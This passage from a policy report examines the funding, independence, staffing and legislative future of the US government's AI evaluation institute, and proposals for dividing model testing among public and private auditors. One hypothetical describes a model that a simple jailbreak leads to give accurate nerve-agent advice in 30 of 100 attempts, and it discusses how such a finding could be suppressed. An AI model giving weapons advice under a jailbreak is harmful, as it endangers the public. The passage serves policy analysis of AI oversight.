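The president proposes the institute's budget, Congress decides it, and the Commerce Department manages the money. The fiscal 2026 wording, "up to" $10 million, sets no minimum, so under it the department could have given the institute less. At IFP's rate of $454,000 per person, a $1 million cut would mean about two fewer people, or most of one team.

There is no public evidence that the administration has punished the institute this way. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the institute for 2027. In July, six weeks after the Journal's report, Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. He said this while colleagues were reportedly limiting what the institute could publish.

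If the halt continues, NIST cannot publish the eight reports it promised for 2027. Congress could protect publication by releasing part of the new money only as NIST publishes the reports.

### An informal line to the White House

Formally, the institute reports to the NIST director. The Associated Press reported in November that institute officials "recently were asked to informally report" to a White House office, which the story does not name. Its sources were two former officials who knew about the conversations and wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The headline states that staff "are reporting" to the White House, but the quoted sentence establishes only that they were asked to.

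An informal arrangement can affect findings even if nobody orders a change. For example, if a White House aide asks to see drafts a week early and then complains about a report that embarrasses an American company, the staff may word the next one more carefully. A formal transfer would leave documents that Congress or an inspector general could request, but an informal arrangement may leave only a few calendar entries.

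The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the institute. Its statement instead mentioned the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, and none of the members Trump named comes from the Commerce Department. The others he named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

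The Force's stated job is to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Trump's announcement gave it no role in testing models and that it has no statutory authority. Its members still have considerable power through their own agencies. Kupor's office, for example, approves the direct hiring and higher pay that the institute needs to recruit experts.

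Other departments are already organizing to work with the Force. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, partly to work with Clayton. In early December government officials met with AI companies to plan the next steps under the White House accord. The companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies want the independent committee overseeing this work to meet by 31 January 2027. If the Force comes to rely on those auditors for information about new models, the institute could lose influence even without interference in its tests.

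### Influence or interference

The critics in the Associated Press (AP) story fear that findings will be softened and that the White House will politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on such powerful technology. The Brennan Center had similar concerns in June. Its *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration is undermining trust in its oversight of AI by weakening agencies and being open to outside interests.

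Other people told the Associated Press that a closer relationship with the White House could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because an institute far from the White House may be easy to ignore. Transformer argues that the American system for vetting models has little effect on outcomes, partly because the administration could sideline CAISI. Distance also gave the institute little protection in June, when White House officials reportedly stopped its reports even though it was formally inside the Commerce Department.

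Direct access to the White House could be useful even if the public never saw the test results. If testers found that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks, telling the White House might delay the release, while a public report could alert attackers. But private advice is useful only if officials want to hear bad news, and outsiders cannot check whether officials acted on it. The closer relationship has not visibly brought the institute more money so far.

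A White House that relies on the institute might fund it well and still keep the institute's reports private. To protect its independence, the institute would need to be free to publish the findings it sends to the White House without asking permission.

### What happens to an unwelcome result

Suppose testers examine an American model three weeks before its release. In 30 of 100 attempts, a simple jailbreak gets it to give accurate advice on making a nerve agent. The developer has announced the release date, and the White House has praised the model as proof of American leadership.

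If the institute's own chemists made the discovery, their report would go to the director, then to NIST, the Commerce Department and possibly the White House. An official at any stage could stop it. The developer could also object that the report revealed confidential information. The staff could still warn the developer privately, and the developer might fix the problem before release. They could also tell Congress, since federal law gives some protection to employees who report dangers to public safety, but an employee in her one-year trial period might not want to rely on it.

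If scientists at a national laboratory made the discovery, the Energy Department would have its own copy of the result. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has no authority over that department, and the 2024 memorandum gives neither department a veto over what the other publishes. But Energy Department officials could classify the result or refuse to release it. The two secretaries also serve the same president, so the White House could order both departments to withhold it.

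A contractor's freedom to publish depends largely on its agreement with the institute. If the institute has to approve publication, anyone who can silence the institute can also silence the contractor. A research partner with its own right to publish is harder to silence. Scale AI published DualChem, but a benchmark covering many models is less sensitive than a warning about one unreleased product. The developer's terms of access might forbid such a warning, and even if they didn't, the contractor might keep quiet to protect its sales.

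A nonprofit with its own funding has no government contract to lose, but its donors could press it to stay silent, particularly if they had invested in AI companies. If it tested the model before release, the developer could use the terms of access to stop publication. After the release, the nonprofit could buy ordinary access, repeat the test and publish without asking any official. The developer could close the nonprofit's account, but another group could run the same test. The public would get the warning only after the model was on sale, and the nonprofit would need a chemist who could judge the answers.

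Outside experts would therefore have given limited protection against the reported June order, which concerned publication, because most outsiders who see unreleased models are bound by agreements with the government or the developer. A finding is much harder to suppress if a second organization has its own copy, has a written right to publish it and does not answer to the same officials as the institute. The British institute met these conditions when it tested Kimi K3, and it could probably have published its results even if the US government had objected. It is a less dependable partner for testing unreleased American models, because the administration has already asked developers once to withhold models from it.

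### What the two bills would change

Congress could make the institute harder to abolish or silence by establishing it in law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) in the House on 18 June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) in the Senate in February.

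| | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|
| Director | The commerce secretary appoints one within three months, with no fixed term | No rules on who leads the center |
| Test results | The director may publish them | No duty to publish them |
| Developers' information | The center needs consent to publish it | Developers decide what is confidential |
| Annual report to Congress | Covers the budget, goals, staffing gaps and emerging capabilities | Covers the work of the center's consortium |
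| Money for the center | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 | No amount in the section creating the center |
| Last reported stage | House committee approved it in June | In committee at the end of August |

H.R. 9363 would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, giving the institute a fourth name. An administration could not abolish the center without Congress while the law was in force. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. These provisions would give the institute some of the prominence that supporters of a closer relationship want, while keeping it formally inside NIST.

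The bill would do less to protect the director or the findings. The secretary could still dismiss a director after four days, and the three-month deadline applies only to the first appointment. Letting the director decide whether to publish would make it harder for an outside official such as Cairncross to claim that power. But the director "may" publish and doesn't have to, so a secretary could appoint someone who preferred not to.

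A confidentiality clause in the draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* could also give developers a veto over some of what the center publishes. The clause would bar the center from publishing information a developer had shared unless the developer agreed. A score from the center's own test may not count as shared information, but the developer could argue that it does if the testers used a special version of the model. Developers now negotiate such restrictions in individual agreements.

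S. 3952 goes further on confidentiality. It would let the developer decide which of the material it contributed was confidential, and only the developer and the center could see that material. Read literally, the bill would prevent the White House from seeing it, but it could also exclude weapons scientists at the national laboratories and NSA specialists, whose help the institute needs. The center could release combined data that did not identify a company, but this would not help the public judge a particular model.

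According to congress.wiki, the Senate bill would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035 and let agencies pay to use the national laboratories. It would also add audits and security rules for temporary fellows. These measures could increase the institute's capacity, but they would not change who can stop a report.

The House bill would authorize $20 million a year for the institute, which is twice its current funding but less than the administration has requested. At IFP's rate, that would support about 44 people. The institute could hire up to 15 of them as technical experts outside the normal hiring rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, which would help it recruit senior staff.

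Committee members recognized that these limits might be too low. Obernolte proposed $100 million a year and an end to the cap on experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported funding above $20 million. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June, after expanding the center's work without increasing its funding. The additions were standards for AI agents and assessments of how far AI systems can carry out AI research themselves.

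The law creating the center would also expire five years after its enactment, so an administration that wanted to close the institute could wait for the law to lapse. If the law passed in early 2027, it would expire in early 2032, several months before the end of the last year of authorized funding.

Stronger wording could require the director to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, or send Congress the full result with a written reason for withholding it. Secret details could go into a classified annex. A fixed term could make it harder to remove a director over one report, although courts might limit Congress's power to restrict dismissals. Officials could still apply pressure, but they would have to explain more of their decisions in writing.

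The Senate bill was still in committee on 31 August, according to Modern Action, and its latest recorded action was a corrected printing. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and could revise the provisions on money, publication and the director.

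## Proposals for dividing the work

Neither bill specifies which tests the institute should run itself and which to leave to others. Regulators of older industries have faced the same choice. For example, government inspectors check new aircraft designs, while private firms audit company accounts. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine such arrangements in *Public vs Private Bodies* and drew a rule for AI from them.

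### Nine industries and a three-step rule

Eight of the nine arrangements are American. They cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's auditing of large online platforms.

For each one, Stein and colleagues recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They then rated seven conditions in the industry as low, medium or high. When they could not measure a condition directly, they used a substitute, such as an expert's typical salary to estimate how rare the skill is.

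Government bodies did more of the auditing when the possible harm to outsiders was high, the risk was uncertain, a company's claims were costly to check, and the information was secret. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". Governments also did more when a few companies dominated the market, probably because governments then had fewer audits to carry out.

The rule for choosing an auditor has three steps:

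1. Judge how critical the audit is. A public body, or an auditor it appoints, should carry out a critical one.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private auditors make more sense when there are many audits and few secrets.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits: a public body, an auditor it appoints, an auditor the company selects, or the company's own staff.

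Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in AI tests that involve critical risks, sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could handle simple benchmarks, company governance and most security audits. This division can change over time. In industries such as aviation and medical devices, regulators learned from their access to companies and wrote clearer standards, which later let private auditors take over some of the work.

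The study describes what regulators do but does not measure whether it works. It assumes that auditing works well when the auditor's strengths match the conditions in the industry. That assumption needs testing, because the American aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

It is also unclear which industry AI resembles. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), the seven conditions average 1.43 for company accounts and 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. Stein and colleagues put advanced AI between 1.7 and 2.86, which covers more than half the scale.

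The rule treats public bodies as the most independent auditors because companies neither choose nor pay them. It gives little weight to pressure from political leaders, so it would assign the most sensitive tests to the bodies most exposed to that pressure. It also assumes that auditors have a legal right to inspect, which the institute lacks.

### The estimate of hundreds of staff

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a country the size of the United States could need hundreds of AI auditors. For each industry, they divided the number of auditing staff by revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. The table repeats the calculation for a $100 billion industry.

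| Industry | Auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | At $25 billion | At $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.92 | 723 | 2,892 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 164 | 654 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.58 | 340 | 1,358 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.67 | 1,667 | 6,667 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.19 | 5 | 19 |

The AI industry's growth far beyond $25 billion does not mean the institute needs thousands of auditors. Much of a developer's extra revenue comes from more customers using the same models, and extra customers don't make a model take longer to test. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue may not match the demand for audits, and call their figures a "first, simplistic estimate".

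The rates are also unreliable. The aviation rate is based on revenue from aircraft sales, but the rates for power grids and nuclear plants are based only on revenue from cybersecurity sales, a much smaller market, which makes them look high. The nuclear rate of 66.67 staff per $1 billion also appears to be wrong, because 36 staff and the stated revenue of $0.36 billion give 100. For several agencies, Stein and colleagues had to assume that staff divided their time equally among their duties.

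A survey in the same study offers a better starting point because it counts the work per model. Eleven specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits estimated what thorough testing would require within one to three years if the risks proved critical:

- 10 to 100 people for a month to red-team a model with subject experts;
- another 10 to 100 people for a month to find out what it can do with the best tools and set-up;
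- 3 to 20 people for a month to judge the results.

That adds up to 23 to 220 months of work per model. Testing ten models a year would take 230 to 2,200 months, or about 19 to 183 full-time staff. The low figure is close to the institute's estimated total staff of 22, and the high figure is close to the 185 in IFP's "equipped" center. The range is too wide to set a budget, but it suggests that the government needs dozens of testers and possibly more than a hundred. Some of them could work for the national laboratories or the NSA.

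### Four tasks under the rule

Applied to four tasks the institute might take on, the rule suggests this division:

| Task | Who designs it | Who runs it | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapons evaluation | Weapons scientists at a national laboratory | The laboratory, with the institute's engineers setting up the model | A second laboratory and a cleared nuclear scientist at the institute |
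| Cyberattack test with safeguards removed | The institute's cyber team, with advice from the NSA | The institute, on an isolated network | The institute, with NSA specialists checking a sample |
| Public benchmark | A university, nonprofit or company | Any competent evaluator, including the developer | The evaluator, with the institute repeating surprising results |
| Audit of a developer's security practices | The institute and CISA, after consulting industry | A private auditor that the institute assigns | The auditor, with the institute reviewing the evidence |

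The nuclear evaluation is critical on every measure, so only the first step of the rule is needed to assign it. The scientists work for a contractor, but they count as publicly appointed auditors because the government directs them. The institute has no nuclear scientists and would have to hire one to judge the results itself.

The cyberattack test is also critical, but the institute already has the skills to run it. A model that never refuses a request would be valuable to criminals, and each organization that holds a copy gives them another place to steal it from. The institute should therefore run the model in one place and give the NSA the transcripts rather than the model.

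A public benchmark needs much less government labour. The specialists in the survey thought one to three people could run a set of automated tests in a week. The institute should still check some results in case a model has trained on the answers. It should also check the steps a model took as well as its final answers. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that an AI agent could book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

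The security audit is the hardest task to assign. Private companies already test networks and inspect buildings for other industries, so they could do this work efficiently. For one audit, the survey suggests a month's work by two to five people to collect the evidence and by one to three to judge it. Auditing six developers once a year would take 18 to 48 person-months, or up to four full-time staff. To do this itself, the institute would have to give up more than a whole team. But an auditor checking whether foreign spies could steal a model may need secret intelligence about their methods, so the NSA should take part in those audits.

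### A National AI Laboratory

The institute's main difficulty is hiring enough senior people. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor its own research center, the National AI Laboratory. It would be a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), as nearly all the Energy Department's laboratories are, so a contractor would run it and employ the researchers. They would study how to predict a model's behaviour, test new models at short notice and advise the Commerce Department on standards and export controls.

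A small version of the plan would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It could start sooner than the full version but would do only some of the work. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

That comparison probably understates the cost of the full laboratory. Spending $130 million on 700 people comes to about $186,000 per person, less than half of IFP's $454,000 for AI evaluation staff. At IFP's rate, $130 million would support about 286 people, and 700 people would cost about $318 million.

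An exemption from the federal pay scale would let the laboratory compete for senior researchers, but Congress would still have to provide the money. Commerce could attract some of them at lower salaries if its agreement with the laboratory guaranteed their right to publish. Without that guarantee, officials could withhold the laboratory's reports, as they reportedly withheld the institute's.

The Federation estimates that setting up a new center takes about 18 months. NIST's existing cybersecurity center, which the nonprofit MITRE runs, took 17 months from the first public notice in April 2013 to the final contract in September 2014. For a new one, Commerce would have to:

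- publish at least three notices over 90 days;
- submit the plan to the White House's procurement office for review;
- show that no existing source can meet the need;
- choose an operator without conflicts of interest.

If Commerce published the first notice in January 2027, the laboratory could open in mid-2028. It would then have to recruit staff and agree on terms of access with developers, so it can't relieve the institute's immediate shortage.

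The Commerce Department might struggle to show that no existing source could do the work. The Federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute focuses on defence, MITRE's center focuses on cybersecurity, and the Energy Department's laboratories focus on using AI for science. This is a reasonable argument for a new center that studies AI measurement in general, but it is weaker for nuclear risks, since NNSA spent a year testing Anthropic's models.

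The Federation proposes that CAISI evaluate the laboratory's work for Commerce, so the plan needs a strong institute as well as a new laboratory. But a laboratory that paid much more could recruit the institute's best people. If the laboratory hired two members of a three-person team, the institute might no longer be able to judge its work in that field. The institute would still need its own expert in each field, plus people to negotiate access and decide what to test.

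The laboratory would depend on Commerce for contracts and for renewal of its agreement at least every five years. The Federation wants the laboratory to help promote American AI exports as well as find security risks. These aims can conflict, because a report of a serious flaw in an American model could reduce its developer's foreign sales. Experts convened by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, advise sponsors to set the objectives and let the laboratory choose the methods. This would give the researchers some independence, but Commerce could still avoid an unwelcome finding by not requesting the test.

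### A foundation for private money

The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could raise money from companies and philanthropies. IFP expects the foundation to pay for fellowships and ambitious partnerships with industry while Congress continues to fund the institute's core work. The Federation of American Scientists likens the proposed foundation to the one that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but doubts that it could provide large, lasting technical capacity. The sponsors first introduced the bill in the previous Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it becomes law by then.

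The foundation would relieve a shortage of flexible money. If it spent $2 million a year on ten fellows at $200,000 each, the number of people evaluating models would rise by more than half, from about 18 to 28.

If an AI developer gave the money, however, it would fund the jobs of more than a third of the testers, who might have to test its models. Managers might hesitate to issue a harsh report for fear of losing the next gift.

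The foundation could reduce this risk by pooling gifts, naming its donors, collecting several years' funding in advance and giving donors no say in choosing fellows. Refusing money from developers would reduce the risk further, but would exclude some of the richest potential donors. In any case, permanent government staff should choose the tests, grade the results and write the reports. Fellows could develop tests in new subjects, where the institute most needs extra skills.

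Commerce could also find public money for the institute without a new law. According to IFP, NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible. Moving 2% of the flexible part would give the institute about $15 million but take the same amount from the rest of NIST, which already faces cuts. Commerce also has a fund for one-time investments, which could pay for computers but not for ongoing salaries.

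### The Great American AI Act

The most ambitious proposal in Congress would give the institute much more money and create a market of private auditors for it to supervise. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it as a draft for comment on 4 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The draft would also override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

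Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and retain an auditor licensed by the institute, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The auditor would check whether the plan was adequate and whether the developer followed it, then report to the institute. The institute could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or used outdated methods.

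The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers harm that a model causes in particular ways, such as helping to make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A developer's plan would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed this risk.

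Auditors would find that standard hard to apply because they have no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. Two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and a developer could then hire the more favourable one. Polluting plants in Gujarat could also choose their auditors until the experiment there ended that practice. The institute could write conflict-of-interest rules requiring it to assign the auditors, if the final law allowed that.

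The draft authorizes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, enough for about 220 people at IFP's rate. The institute could hire technical experts at the higher pay that H.R. 9363 allows, but without that bill's limit on their number. It could also charge auditors and large developers fees to cover its costs, and spend the money without waiting for Congress. Compulsory fees are safer than gifts because a developer can't stop paying after a bad report.

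The draft also provides for joint testing with the national laboratories. The institute would normally have to pay for their help, but the commerce secretary could waive the charge. The laboratories would then have to find the money elsewhere, which could make them reluctant to release their best scientists.

Licensed auditors would add capacity and see company records that the institute does not see, but the institute would depend on their reports. The summary guarantees access for auditors, though it does not guarantee that the government would test every new model before release. If only three organizations qualified for a licence, the institute might also hesitate to revoke one, because that auditor's customers would have no alternative.

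The institute would therefore need staff who could repeat part of an audit. Rechecking two developers a year, with five people spending a month on each, would take ten person-months, less than one full-time job. The institute would also need lawyers and compliance specialists to run the licensing system, and none of its six teams does this work.

A confidentiality clause could weaken this supervision. If an organization shares information with the institute, the clause would bar governments from using it to regulate that organization's related activities. Read literally, the clause could stop the institute from disciplining an auditor based on the auditor's own reports. The sponsors would need to add an exception.

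Licensing would also change the institute's role. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in January that CAISI should focus on AI standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The draft would let the institute refer violations to the attorney general, which might make developers less willing to volunteer information. Separate teams for licensing and voluntary testing would help only if the law limited what they could share with each other.

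At the same hearing, Obernolte called for a body with a long-term mission, so that each new administration would not have to create its own agency. But the draft's section on the institute would expire after three years, even sooner than H.R. 9363. An auditor might hesitate to hire specialists for a licensing system that could soon end.

By July, the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because most Democrats considered its provision on state laws too broad, according to Transformer. UIDP, an association of universities and companies, expected the sponsors to split the draft into several bills and attach a few provisions to the annual defence bill.

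H.R. 9363 keeps the draft's provision for the institute's legal status but drops the licensed auditors and the $100 million. Transformer reports that a House rule on spending ceilings helped keep the bill at $20 million.

### Moving the institute

H.R. 9363 would also order a study of moving the institute out of NIST, to another Commerce office or a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. They worry that Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with finding dangers in American products.

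Moving the institute to the Energy Department would bring it closest to the skills it lacks, and it would no longer be an outside customer of the national laboratories. But it would depend on a department whose largest AI program relies on partnerships with developers. Nuclear findings would still fall under the same classification rules, and the institute would lose whatever protection it gets from being in a different department. It would also have to bring its language-model engineers and keep enough control over their time to continue testing cyber skills and AI agents.

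The War Department knows more about military threats and has much more money. It is also a major customer for AI, and its dispute with Anthropic shows how a disagreement over sales could interfere with access for testing. The State Department could help the institute work with foreign governments, but has little of the technical expertise the institute is short of. In either department, the institute would need to keep almost all of its current testing skills.

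Moving the institute out of NIST but keeping it in the Commerce Department would not add any experts. The move might give the institute's director more influence with the secretary but weaken ties to NIST's measurement scientists. The institute would still need their knowledge to judge whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to.

The White House has reportedly planned a partial move that requires no new law. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior institute officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, according to The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute. The Associated Press later described informal reporting to the White House, which may be the same arrangement.

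This would address the institute's lack of influence. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government's export controls took it offline, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. Officials in the White House could explain such findings before a decision, but they would depend more directly on the people who reportedly limited the institute's publications. Losing three people would also cut the institute's estimated staff by about a seventh, and the remaining teams would need other senior experts to check their work and train newcomers.

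A transfer to another department would disrupt testing for a while. The institute might have to renegotiate its agreements with the five developers, as it did with two of them after its mission changed in 2025. It would also need new computer systems and security approvals, and some staff might leave rather than move. Transformer does not expect the institute to leave NIST soon.
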